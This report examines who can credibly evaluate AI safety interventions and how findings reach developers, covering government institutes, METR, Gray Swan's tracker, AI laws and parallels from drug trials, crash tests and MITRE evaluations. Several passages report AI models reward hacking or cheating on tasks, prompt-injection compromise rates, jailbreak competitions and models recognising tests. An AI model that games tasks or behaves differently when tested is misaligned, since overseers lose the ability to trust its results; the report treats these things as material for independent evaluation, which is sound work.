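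The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In February 2025, under its old name, it agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* explains that developers could volunteer to take the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale AI compared this to college readiness tests. Students with poor scores can also choose not to send them. A government that sees only the results companies choose to share has the same problem as a reviewer who sees only published trials, because poor results are more likely to be missing.

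### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators told NPR in 2026 that their relationship with AI companies was very unequal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

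SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that tests what models know about biology, had even less time. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with Astra before the public release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, but it then received only four business days.

Four days is enough to compare two system prompts or to run a model with and without a filter on a few thousand requests, if the company allows it. It is too short to compare two training methods, since each needs tuning and several training runs. Evaluators who arrive just before a release therefore can't compare the training methods used on the model, however much access they get.

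METR, a non-profit organisation that tests leading models, has disclosed its ties to AI companies in detail. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* recounts how Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, partly because she thought a neutral third party should do such tests. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and controls its own methods. In one report, it also said it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing. It shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some people who worked on that report had close personal relationships with company employees.

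These ties are a fair reason for caution, but they are unusually easy to weigh because METR described them itself. Readers know much less about the ties of evaluators who publish no such statement.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first embedded evaluation partnership, which will give staff of the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. An employee who works on alignment can train a model with and without an intervention, so the Accenture partnership could be the first to give outsiders enough access for a proper comparison. But employees also read documents and test models, and if Accenture's staff can do only those things, they won't be able to run one.

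Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's tools to businesses. The two companies didn't address this potential conflict of interest in their press releases, according to NPR. The arrangement uncomfortably resembles Arthur Andersen's, although that proves nothing about the quality of Accenture's work. An embedded team would be easier to believe if it had no other business with the company and could publish without the company's approval. It would also need access to the model months before release, while the developer was still choosing between interventions.

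### Academic groups

University researchers have the opposite strengths. With an open model, they can change the training, steer the activations, remove every safeguard, publish what they like and give others everything needed to repeat the work, all without permission from the company that made the model. This is why so much of the useful evidence comes from small open models.

Many academics are testing a method of their own, so they aren't neutral by default. Their tests are also often small, like the independent drug trials. A credible academic comparison would come from a group that has no method of its own in the test, can afford several training runs per arm, and lets each method's creators choose the settings for that method.

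### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

*Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026, is a public record of how leading models do on 17 safety benchmarks. It has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs them on each new release and says it publishes every result. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and lets anyone reuse its charts and the data behind them.

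OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. But Google led on resisting prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened when attackers kept trying.

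Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which model they are attacking. In one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Hiding the names is simple, and comparisons of interventions should do it too, because an attacker who expects a defence to be weak may try harder to beat it.

According to UA.News, the company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control of the findings. But its business depends on the companies it ranks. *Forbes' Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reported in May 2026 that its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It also described Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's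 GPT-6.2 Astra later came first for reward hacking.

The other results give little sign of favouritism. Google DeepMind and xAI are clients too, and their models came last in the same test. Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, yet an Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection. But bias can affect the choice of tests as well as the scores, and nobody can check for that while the test items are private.

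The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a benchmark in autumn 2026 that offers a partial check on these results. On this benchmark, CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of cheating at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Gemini and Grok models cheated at least 75% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Both groups found that Claude cheats much less than Gemini and Grok. They disagree about which models come next, perhaps because they used different tasks and definitions. CheatBench appeared before GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't confirm or refute that model's first place. Together, the two tests seem reliable enough to separate good performers from bad ones, but not to rank them exactly.

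For someone choosing an intervention, the tracker has the same limitation as any ranking of finished products, with one possible exception. On 2 December, Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which appears to be Nvidia's model with Gray Swan's own protection. Testing that version against the ordinary one would be a real comparison of interventions, and it would be useful because attackers compromised the ordinary Nemotron so easily. But Gray Swan sells protection for AI systems, so it would be judging its own product with questions nobody else can see. An outside team should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

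### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the question and protocol | Access to interventions | Publication, data and replication | Ties to declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own studies | The developer | The developer | Complete | The developer decides, and outsiders usually can't repeat the work | Jobs, and often shares |
| The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange | The two companies | The rival company | Temporary, with filters relaxed | Both published at once, but a repeat needs new permission | Direct competitors |
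| UK and US government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, with the developer's consent | More than most outsiders get, but voluntary | Varies; under the 2025 US deal, developers could keep results from the institute | OpenAI's money in a fund that the UK institute runs |
| METR | Not the companies, apart from some free computing | METR | Some unreleased models, by consent | Publishes reports with its ties, but a repeat needs the same access | Shared offices and personal relationships |
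| Accenture at Anthropic | Has other business with Anthropic | No common standard | Similar to an employee's | No common standard | Promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses |
| Academic groups | Mostly universities and grants | The researchers | Complete, but only on open models | Free to publish and share, so anyone can repeat the work | Often testing their own method |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan, by its own account | Gray Swan, with Nvidia on 12 tests | Mostly finished models | Open scores, private test items | Ranked companies are clients; co-founder on OpenAI's board as of May 2026 |

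No evaluator in the table has both complete access to a frontier model and independence from its developer. The shop's developer is in a better position than any of them for her own decision, because she can switch her prompts and filters on and off and gains nothing by choosing the worse one. If she bought her classifier from one of the two companies in the test, though, she should ask a colleague who didn't choose it to grade the answers.

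### What the standards and laws require

Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It covers the minimum conditions for an evaluation and includes a list of questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, so outsiders could tell that the four SecureBio had were far too few. But the standard gave SecureBio no power to demand more time.

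Such disclosures would be much more useful for comparing interventions if evaluators also said which safeguards they could switch off and whether they tested the model with and without them. An evaluator can answer this in a sentence, and repeated answers of "none" would show that outside evaluations had tested only the finished product.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The companies could keep that promise by having an auditor check that they have a filter, test it every month and investigate its failures, even if the auditor never learns whether a cheaper filter would work better.

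Kokotajlo wants the law to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. No law did so when he spoke to NPR, which describes outside evaluation under the European Union's AI Act as recommended rather than required. The code of practice that accompanies the Act goes further, according to Koivula and Tlaie, by setting out when a developer needs an independent assessment.

American states are approaching the problem through auditing. Illinois's SB 315 would stop companies from declining an audit, and California's registry of auditors can help them find a qualified one. Neither measure gives auditors the right to test a model with a safeguard removed. An auditor who may inspect a system but not change it can run only what Anthropic calls an observational test.

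A legal right to run causal tests could start narrowly, with filters and system prompts, which a developer can switch off for one account in an isolated environment without retraining the model or handing over its weights. For training methods, a law could require the developer to keep a copy of the model from before its safety training and let an approved team test it on the developer's own computers. That would show how much the safety training achieved as a whole. To compare that training with a rival method, the developer would still have to train another version of the model. This is so expensive that a regulator could reasonably require it only when the choice of method was in serious dispute.

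## Getting developers to act on the findings

A large, fair and independently funded comparison can still change very little. A $130 million trial found that the cheapest drugs for high blood pressure worked at least as well as much more expensive ones, yet most doctors kept starting patients on something else. Comparative findings seem to have more effect when someone is required to follow them, or when customers or regulators can penalise a company for ignoring them. There is very little evidence that published comparisons have changed what AI developers do. Researchers can still improve their chances of influencing developers by giving them something usable, early enough to affect how they train the next model.

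### A large trial with a small effect

The US government's ALLHAT trial ran from 1994 to 2002 and compared four blood-pressure drugs in patients aged 55 or over who had at least one other risk factor for heart disease. According to *Risk of hospitalized and non-hospitalized gastrointestinal bleeding in ALLHAT trial participants*, the trial randomly assigned 15,255 patients to chlorthalidone and about 9,000 to each of three newer drugs (amlodipine, lisinopril and doxazosin). Chlorthalidone is a thiazide-type diuretic, an old kind of drug that makes the body shed salt and water.

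Ashton, Khan and colleagues (2007) report in *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention* that a 90-day supply of a similar diuretic cost their Houston hospital $0.63, compared with $63.54 for amlodipine.

The researchers stopped the doxazosin arm early because those patients had more cardiovascular problems. The other three drugs had similar rates of the main outcome, fatal heart disease or a non-fatal heart attack. *Timeline of History of Hypertension Treatment* gives rates of 11.5% for chlorthalidone, 11.3% for amlodipine and 11.4% for lisinopril. Chlorthalidone did better on some secondary outcomes. Of the patients assigned to it, 7.7% had heart failure, compared with 10.2% on amlodipine, and 5.6% had a stroke, compared with 6.3% on lisinopril.

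The results made headlines in December 2002. Over the next year, the share of hypertension patients taking a diuretic rose from between 30% and 35% to about 40%, then stopped rising, according to *The Evidence Gap* (2008), a New York Times article. Curt Furberg, the first chair of the trial's steering committee, told the newspaper that the share "should have more than doubled". In *Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010*, Kent, Shimbo and colleagues (2014) found that 19.2% of older Americans just starting treatment were given a thiazide-type diuretic in 2007, and 17.9% in 2010.

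### Why most prescriptions stayed the same

Habit is part of the explanation, but the trial was also open to dispute. Academic experts criticised its design and the government's interpretation. Critics complained that the published conclusion stressed the secondary outcomes and left out the tie on the main one. Drug companies marketed their products heavily, and some paid speakers to present the results favourably. In the year after publication, Pfizer paid one member of the trial's steering committee more than $200,000, mostly in speaking fees.

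The choice of first drug also came to matter less, because some of the rival drugs became cheap generics and doctors increasingly prescribed two drugs together. Kent and colleagues add that later trials and a meta-analysis found no substantial differences between the main classes of drug. Ignoring ALLHAT probably wasted money in 2003, but by 2010 a doctor may have had good reasons to do so.

Explaining the results to doctors in person helped a little. The government announced a $3.7 million campaign, in which 147 of the trial's investigators reached 18,524 physicians. Stafford, Bartholomew and colleagues (2010) found in *Impact of the ALLHAT/JNC7 Dissemination Project on Thiazide-Type Diuretic Use* that the share of hypertension visits involving a thiazide-type diuretic rose by 8.6 percentage points in the counties with the most campaign activity and by 2 points in those with none. Nationally,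 use did not increase between 2004 and 2008.

Ashton and colleagues had a similar experience in Houston, where staff spent 2,131 hours on pocket cards, posters, lectures and reminders. The share of patients on a thiazide rose by 9.1 percentage points in their practice and by 5.8 points in neighbouring practices, which ran a smaller campaign of their own.

RAND researchers found more general reasons why comparative studies fail to change practice, including financial incentives, ambiguous results that each side can interpret in its own favour, and a tendency to assume that newer technology is better (Adams, 2012). AI companies have similar problems. The team that built the current safeguard will look for, and usually find, flaws in a study that favours another one.

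### Decisions that somebody has to obey

England's National Health Service is legally required to act on some comparisons of medical treatments. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares a new treatment with existing ones on benefits and cost. If NICE recommends the treatment in a technology appraisal, the health service must pay for it, normally within three months. This requirement began in 2002.

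Even so, paying for a treatment doesn't make doctors use it. *What's the Evidence That NICE Guidance Has Been Implemented?* (Sheldon, Cullum and colleagues, 2004) examined practice after some of the institute's early appraisals. Prescriptions of some cancer drugs and an obesity drug rose in line with the guidance, but the study found no change in the use of hearing aids, hip replacements or implanted defibrillators. Guidance seemed to work best when doctors already supported it, the evidence was convincing, and it created no unfunded costs. The appraisals predated the legal duty, so the study is better evidence of the limits of official advice than of the duty's effect.

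Advice from a recognised body may still change practice more than a study alone. *Real World Impact of Comparative Effectiveness Research Findings on Clinical Practice* (2014) examined four comparative trials and found no clear pattern of change in the year after publication. Practice moved in line with the results of two of the trials, but new clinical guidelines also supported those changes.

No outside body chooses safety techniques for AI developers in this way. A company's own safety committee could do so if it had the final say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, suggests that safety committees often lack that authority. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment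 without the executives' agreement. A researcher who persuades such a committee may still have to persuade the executives.

### Ratings that customers can see

Car makers have redesigned their cars in response to a published rating. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Many cars did badly because their strongest parts were closer to the middle and missed the barrier. The first 11 models tested all came from fairly expensive brands, and only three earned one of the top two grades.

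Manufacturers responded by strengthening the passenger compartment and extending the structures that absorb crash energy, and later models did much better. The insurers' institute estimated that drivers of cars with the best rating in this test are about 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst. People who choose safe cars may also drive more carefully, so the redesigns may not explain all of that difference.

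The rating had several advantages. It measured one specific weakness that engineers knew how to fix, and insurers and car buyers both cared about it. The testers could also buy a car from a dealer without the manufacturer's permission. Outsiders can test finished AI models in much the same way, as Gray Swan does for its tracker, but they can't buy a version of a commercial model that the developer has trained differently.

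### Buyers' requirements and the law

A large customer can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't meet its standard. Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers to hold a certificate called Cyber Essentials for many contracts involving personal or sensitive data. The certificate requires five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful companies are probably more likely to apply for a certificate, so the requirement itself has almost certainly reduced claims by less than 92%.

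A bank or a ministry could use the same power with an AI vendor by asking for a test of the product with the safeguard on, off, and replaced by the best available alternative. The shop's developer is too small a customer to insist on this, but she could ask for the results of a test that a larger customer has already demanded.

With open models, customers may be the right people to persuade. Mistral, a French company that releases the weights of its models, told Axios that its customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy the models and can build in their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). If so, those customers need to know which controls work best.

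Laws can push developers to act even when their customers don't ask them to. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Following a code of practice is one way to comply. Companies that decline to sign it, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they meet the law. For the most capable models, the code calls for safeguards that are robust to attacks such as jailbreaks, and it uses the current state of the art as the standard for several parts of a developer's work.

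This wording could give developers a reason to act on comparisons. If a good study shows that one filter stops twice as many attacks as another at the same rate of over-refusal, a developer with the weaker filter will find it harder to call its safeguards state of the art. But the code doesn't require developers to use the method that performed best in a study, and a developer can argue that its own model is different.

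So far, the visible effect of European and American law has been on the documents developers publish. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of those frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. None of this shows that the law has led any developer to replace one safety technique with a better one.

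### When companies walk out of the test

The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, has tested security software since 2019. Each year it imitates the methods of real hacking groups and records how much of the attack each product detects. Buyers used the results to compare products, and vendors cited them in their advertising. Participation later fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025).

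Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round of the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations. Selvaraj (2025) wrote in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that the company wanted to concentrate on its own security programme and products, and the other two gave similar reasons. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, gave more reasons in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He said that taking part used a lot of staff time, that MITRE may have made the test too hard, and that it had stopped holding a yearly forum in which companies helped set the test's objectives. An engineer at CrowdStrike, which stayed in, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater" that companies entered for publicity.

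Palo Alto Networks may also have had a simpler reason to withdraw. It said in its withdrawal statement that it had detected every technique in the previous two rounds, so another perfect score would have added little to its advertising, and a lower one would have been embarrassing.

The withdrawals also made the remaining results less useful. According to Techzine, about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack in 2024, while in 2025 the average was close to 100%. Much of that rise came from weaker companies leaving. A buyer who saw only the 2025 table would have learned almost nothing about which product to choose.

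A voluntary comparison of AI safeguards could collapse in the same way, especially if it took up engineers' time just before a release. Anyone who sets one up should agree on its purpose with the developers and keep the workload small. It would also help to list the companies that declined to take part and say which had taken part before.

### Whether the AI Safety Index has changed anything

The Future of Life Institute avoids MITRE's problem by grading companies whether or not they cooperate. For its summer 2026 report, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public information and a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

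The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed out that more than half the companies had answered it. That is some evidence that they care about their grades, although answering a survey doesn't make a model safer. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) also reports that five companies had answered for the winter edition, so the total didn't grow, and that xAI stopped answering.

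The grades show little sign of progress. Between the two editions, only Meta's rose. Those of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and OpenAI's may have fallen too, since the report gives it a C in one place and a C+ in another. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The index didn't prevent this, although the companies might have retreated further without it.

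Grades are a poor measure of the index's effect. The summer edition added two indicators, one of them on military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. Meta's improvement partly reflects a more detailed safety framework, which the approaching legal deadlines could explain just as well. The institute also grades all the leading companies at once, which leaves no ungraded leading company for comparison.

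The institute could get a fair estimate of what its pressure achieves by running an experiment. It makes several recommendations to each company, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or setting numerical risk thresholds. It could choose half of these recommendations at random, press the companies hard on those for a year, and then compare how many from each half the companies had adopted.

Even a successful index would not settle most technical choices. Low grades can embarrass a company with weak safeguards, but the company still has to find out which safeguards to use instead. Some companies may also dismiss the grades because, as Axios notes, several of the reviewers are well known for their serious concerns about advanced AI.

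### Findings that developers make themselves

Developers can act quickly on their own research. When Anthropic published its study of reward hacking in November 2025, it said it was already using inoculation prompting to train Claude. By contrast, the US government was still campaigning for doctors to act on ALLHAT more than three years after the trial's results came out.

The circumstances were very favourable for adoption. The researchers had tested the technique on Anthropic's own training tasks, and it required only a short addition to a prompt and approval from their own colleagues. The company could also keep its existing training process, so nobody had to give up a favourite method.

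This is only one case, and Anthropic's own account is the only evidence for it. Developers seldom announce that they have ignored a finding by their own staff, so the example can't show how often in-house research changes training. It also doesn't show whether other companies adopted the technique. The speed also carries some risk, because a developer can put a method into use before outsiders can check it.

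### Arriving before the decision

Outside researchers usually take much longer. In a 2025 biology trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. The AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the three core tasks, which surprised many experts. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models during the study.

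One of the organisers concluded that careful studies often don't fit commercial schedules, because a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The organiser proposed running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quick tests companies run on every model are reliable. The proposal makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model's weights.

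Comparisons of training methods have an even earlier deadline. Suppose a developer settles its training plan every six months, on 1 January and 1 July. If a study finishes on 15 July instead of 15 June, the developer can't use it until the January plan, six months later, and may have changed its base model by then. Timing matters less for a result about a filter, because the developer can replace a filter at almost any time.

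The twice-yearly schedule could work for interventions too. Researchers could use small open models to narrow 20 methods down to two or three, then ask the developer to run a short test of those on its own model a month or two before it settles the plan. They would need to ask the developer at the start when it will settle the plan, since companies rarely publish that date.

### What a usable finding contains

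How researchers present a finding can matter, as well as when they deliver it. In British Columbia, use of thiazides as the first drug for hypertension rose in 1995 and 1996, when a university group mailed two short letters on the subject to every prescribing physician. *First-Line First?* notes that use then stayed at about 30%, even though more evidence for thiazides kept appearing. The short letters may have influenced physicians more than several long papers did, though the timing could be a coincidence.

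An AI developer needs more than a letter, because its engineers have to build the intervention. A finding should fit on one page, with the code and data behind it. This invented example is for a company that already uses preference training:

| What the developer needs | Example |
|---|---|
| A named technique | After the usual preference training, run DPO on 5,000 pairs that each contain one safe and one unsafe answer |
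| Its cost | $3,000 per training run; refusals of harmless requests rise from 3.0% to 3.4%; coding scores fall by at most 1 point |
| Working code | The training script, the filter that selects the pairs, and every setting the researchers tried |
| A result on a similar model | On a smaller model from the same family, successful attacks fell from 12% to 5%, with three training runs per arm |
| Delivery in time | Six weeks before the company settles its next training plan |

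An engineer can act on the first row, but not on a recommendation like "Safety training should be more robust." The cost row lets a manager weigh the benefit against other uses of the same computers and staff. Working code removes the risk that the company's engineers will build the method badly and conclude that it doesn't work.

Few published results meet all five conditions. Guan and colleagues' method of selecting preference pairs is specific and costs very little, but they tested it on one small model. A company that makes far larger models would reasonably want to see the result repeated on one closer to its own.

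The RAND researchers also suggest agreeing on a study's goals and how to interpret its results before it begins. The developer might promise in writing to adopt a method if it cuts successful attacks by at least a third and raises over-refusal by no more than half a point. The method in the table would pass. A developer that has set its own threshold will find it awkward to argue afterwards that the threshold was wrong. If it refuses to name any result that would change its mind, the researchers will know before spending any money that they should take the study elsewhere.

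### Gaming the rankings

Any ranking that affects sales will tempt companies to improve the score without improving the product. MITRE saw this in 2024, when it added harmless activity to its test to make it more realistic. According to Techzine, some companies responded with settings that raised an alert about almost everything. This improved their detection scores but would have given a real security team more false alarms than it could handle. A Forrester analyst told SecurityWeek that a company claiming 100% had probably used unrealistic settings, shown only its favourable results or treated the exercise as a competition.

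Some car makers also did the minimum. In 2016, the insurers' institute crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough for the same rating. The institute then began to rate the passenger's side too.

But the strengthened driver's side also protected drivers in real crashes. A car maker can't strengthen a car for the test and weaken it again before selling it. Security software is much easier to game because a company can change its settings for a day at no cost. MITRE also announced in advance which threats it would imitate.

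AI models are closer to security software. A developer can make a model refuse more during a test, and the model may recognise the test. Testers should therefore use the version customers get, buy access through an ordinary account where possible, keep some of the questions secret, and score responses to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, as the Artificial Analysis Safety Index does.

Ranking techniques instead of companies also gives developers less reason to cheat, since they gain little from inflating the score of a method they can freely replace. The method's inventors still have a reason to cheat, so the secret questions remain necessary.

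### Helping attackers

The other common objection is that attackers can use a published comparison to find weaknesses. If a report shows that a filter misses 40% of harmful requests written as fiction, attackers will start writing their requests as fiction.

Software security has dealt with this problem for decades, and the evidence favours some disclosure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that publishing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Attackers could often find the flaw anyway, and customers who didn't know about it couldn't protect themselves.

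The comparison with software is imperfect because a software company can usually write a patch, but a new kind of jailbreak may have no known fix. If the model is open, people who have already downloaded it will keep the vulnerable version. Publishing an unfixable weakness mostly helps attackers, unless the warning persuades customers to stop using the model for dangerous work.

Comparing interventions helps here because it usually identifies a stronger defence along with the weak one. Researchers can publish the ranking, the failure rates and the better technique while holding back the prompts that got past the defences. Before publishing, they should tell the affected developers and give them a fixed time to respond. If a weakness could help someone make a biological weapon, even the type of attack may be too dangerous to publish, and the details should go only to the developers and the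 government institutes.
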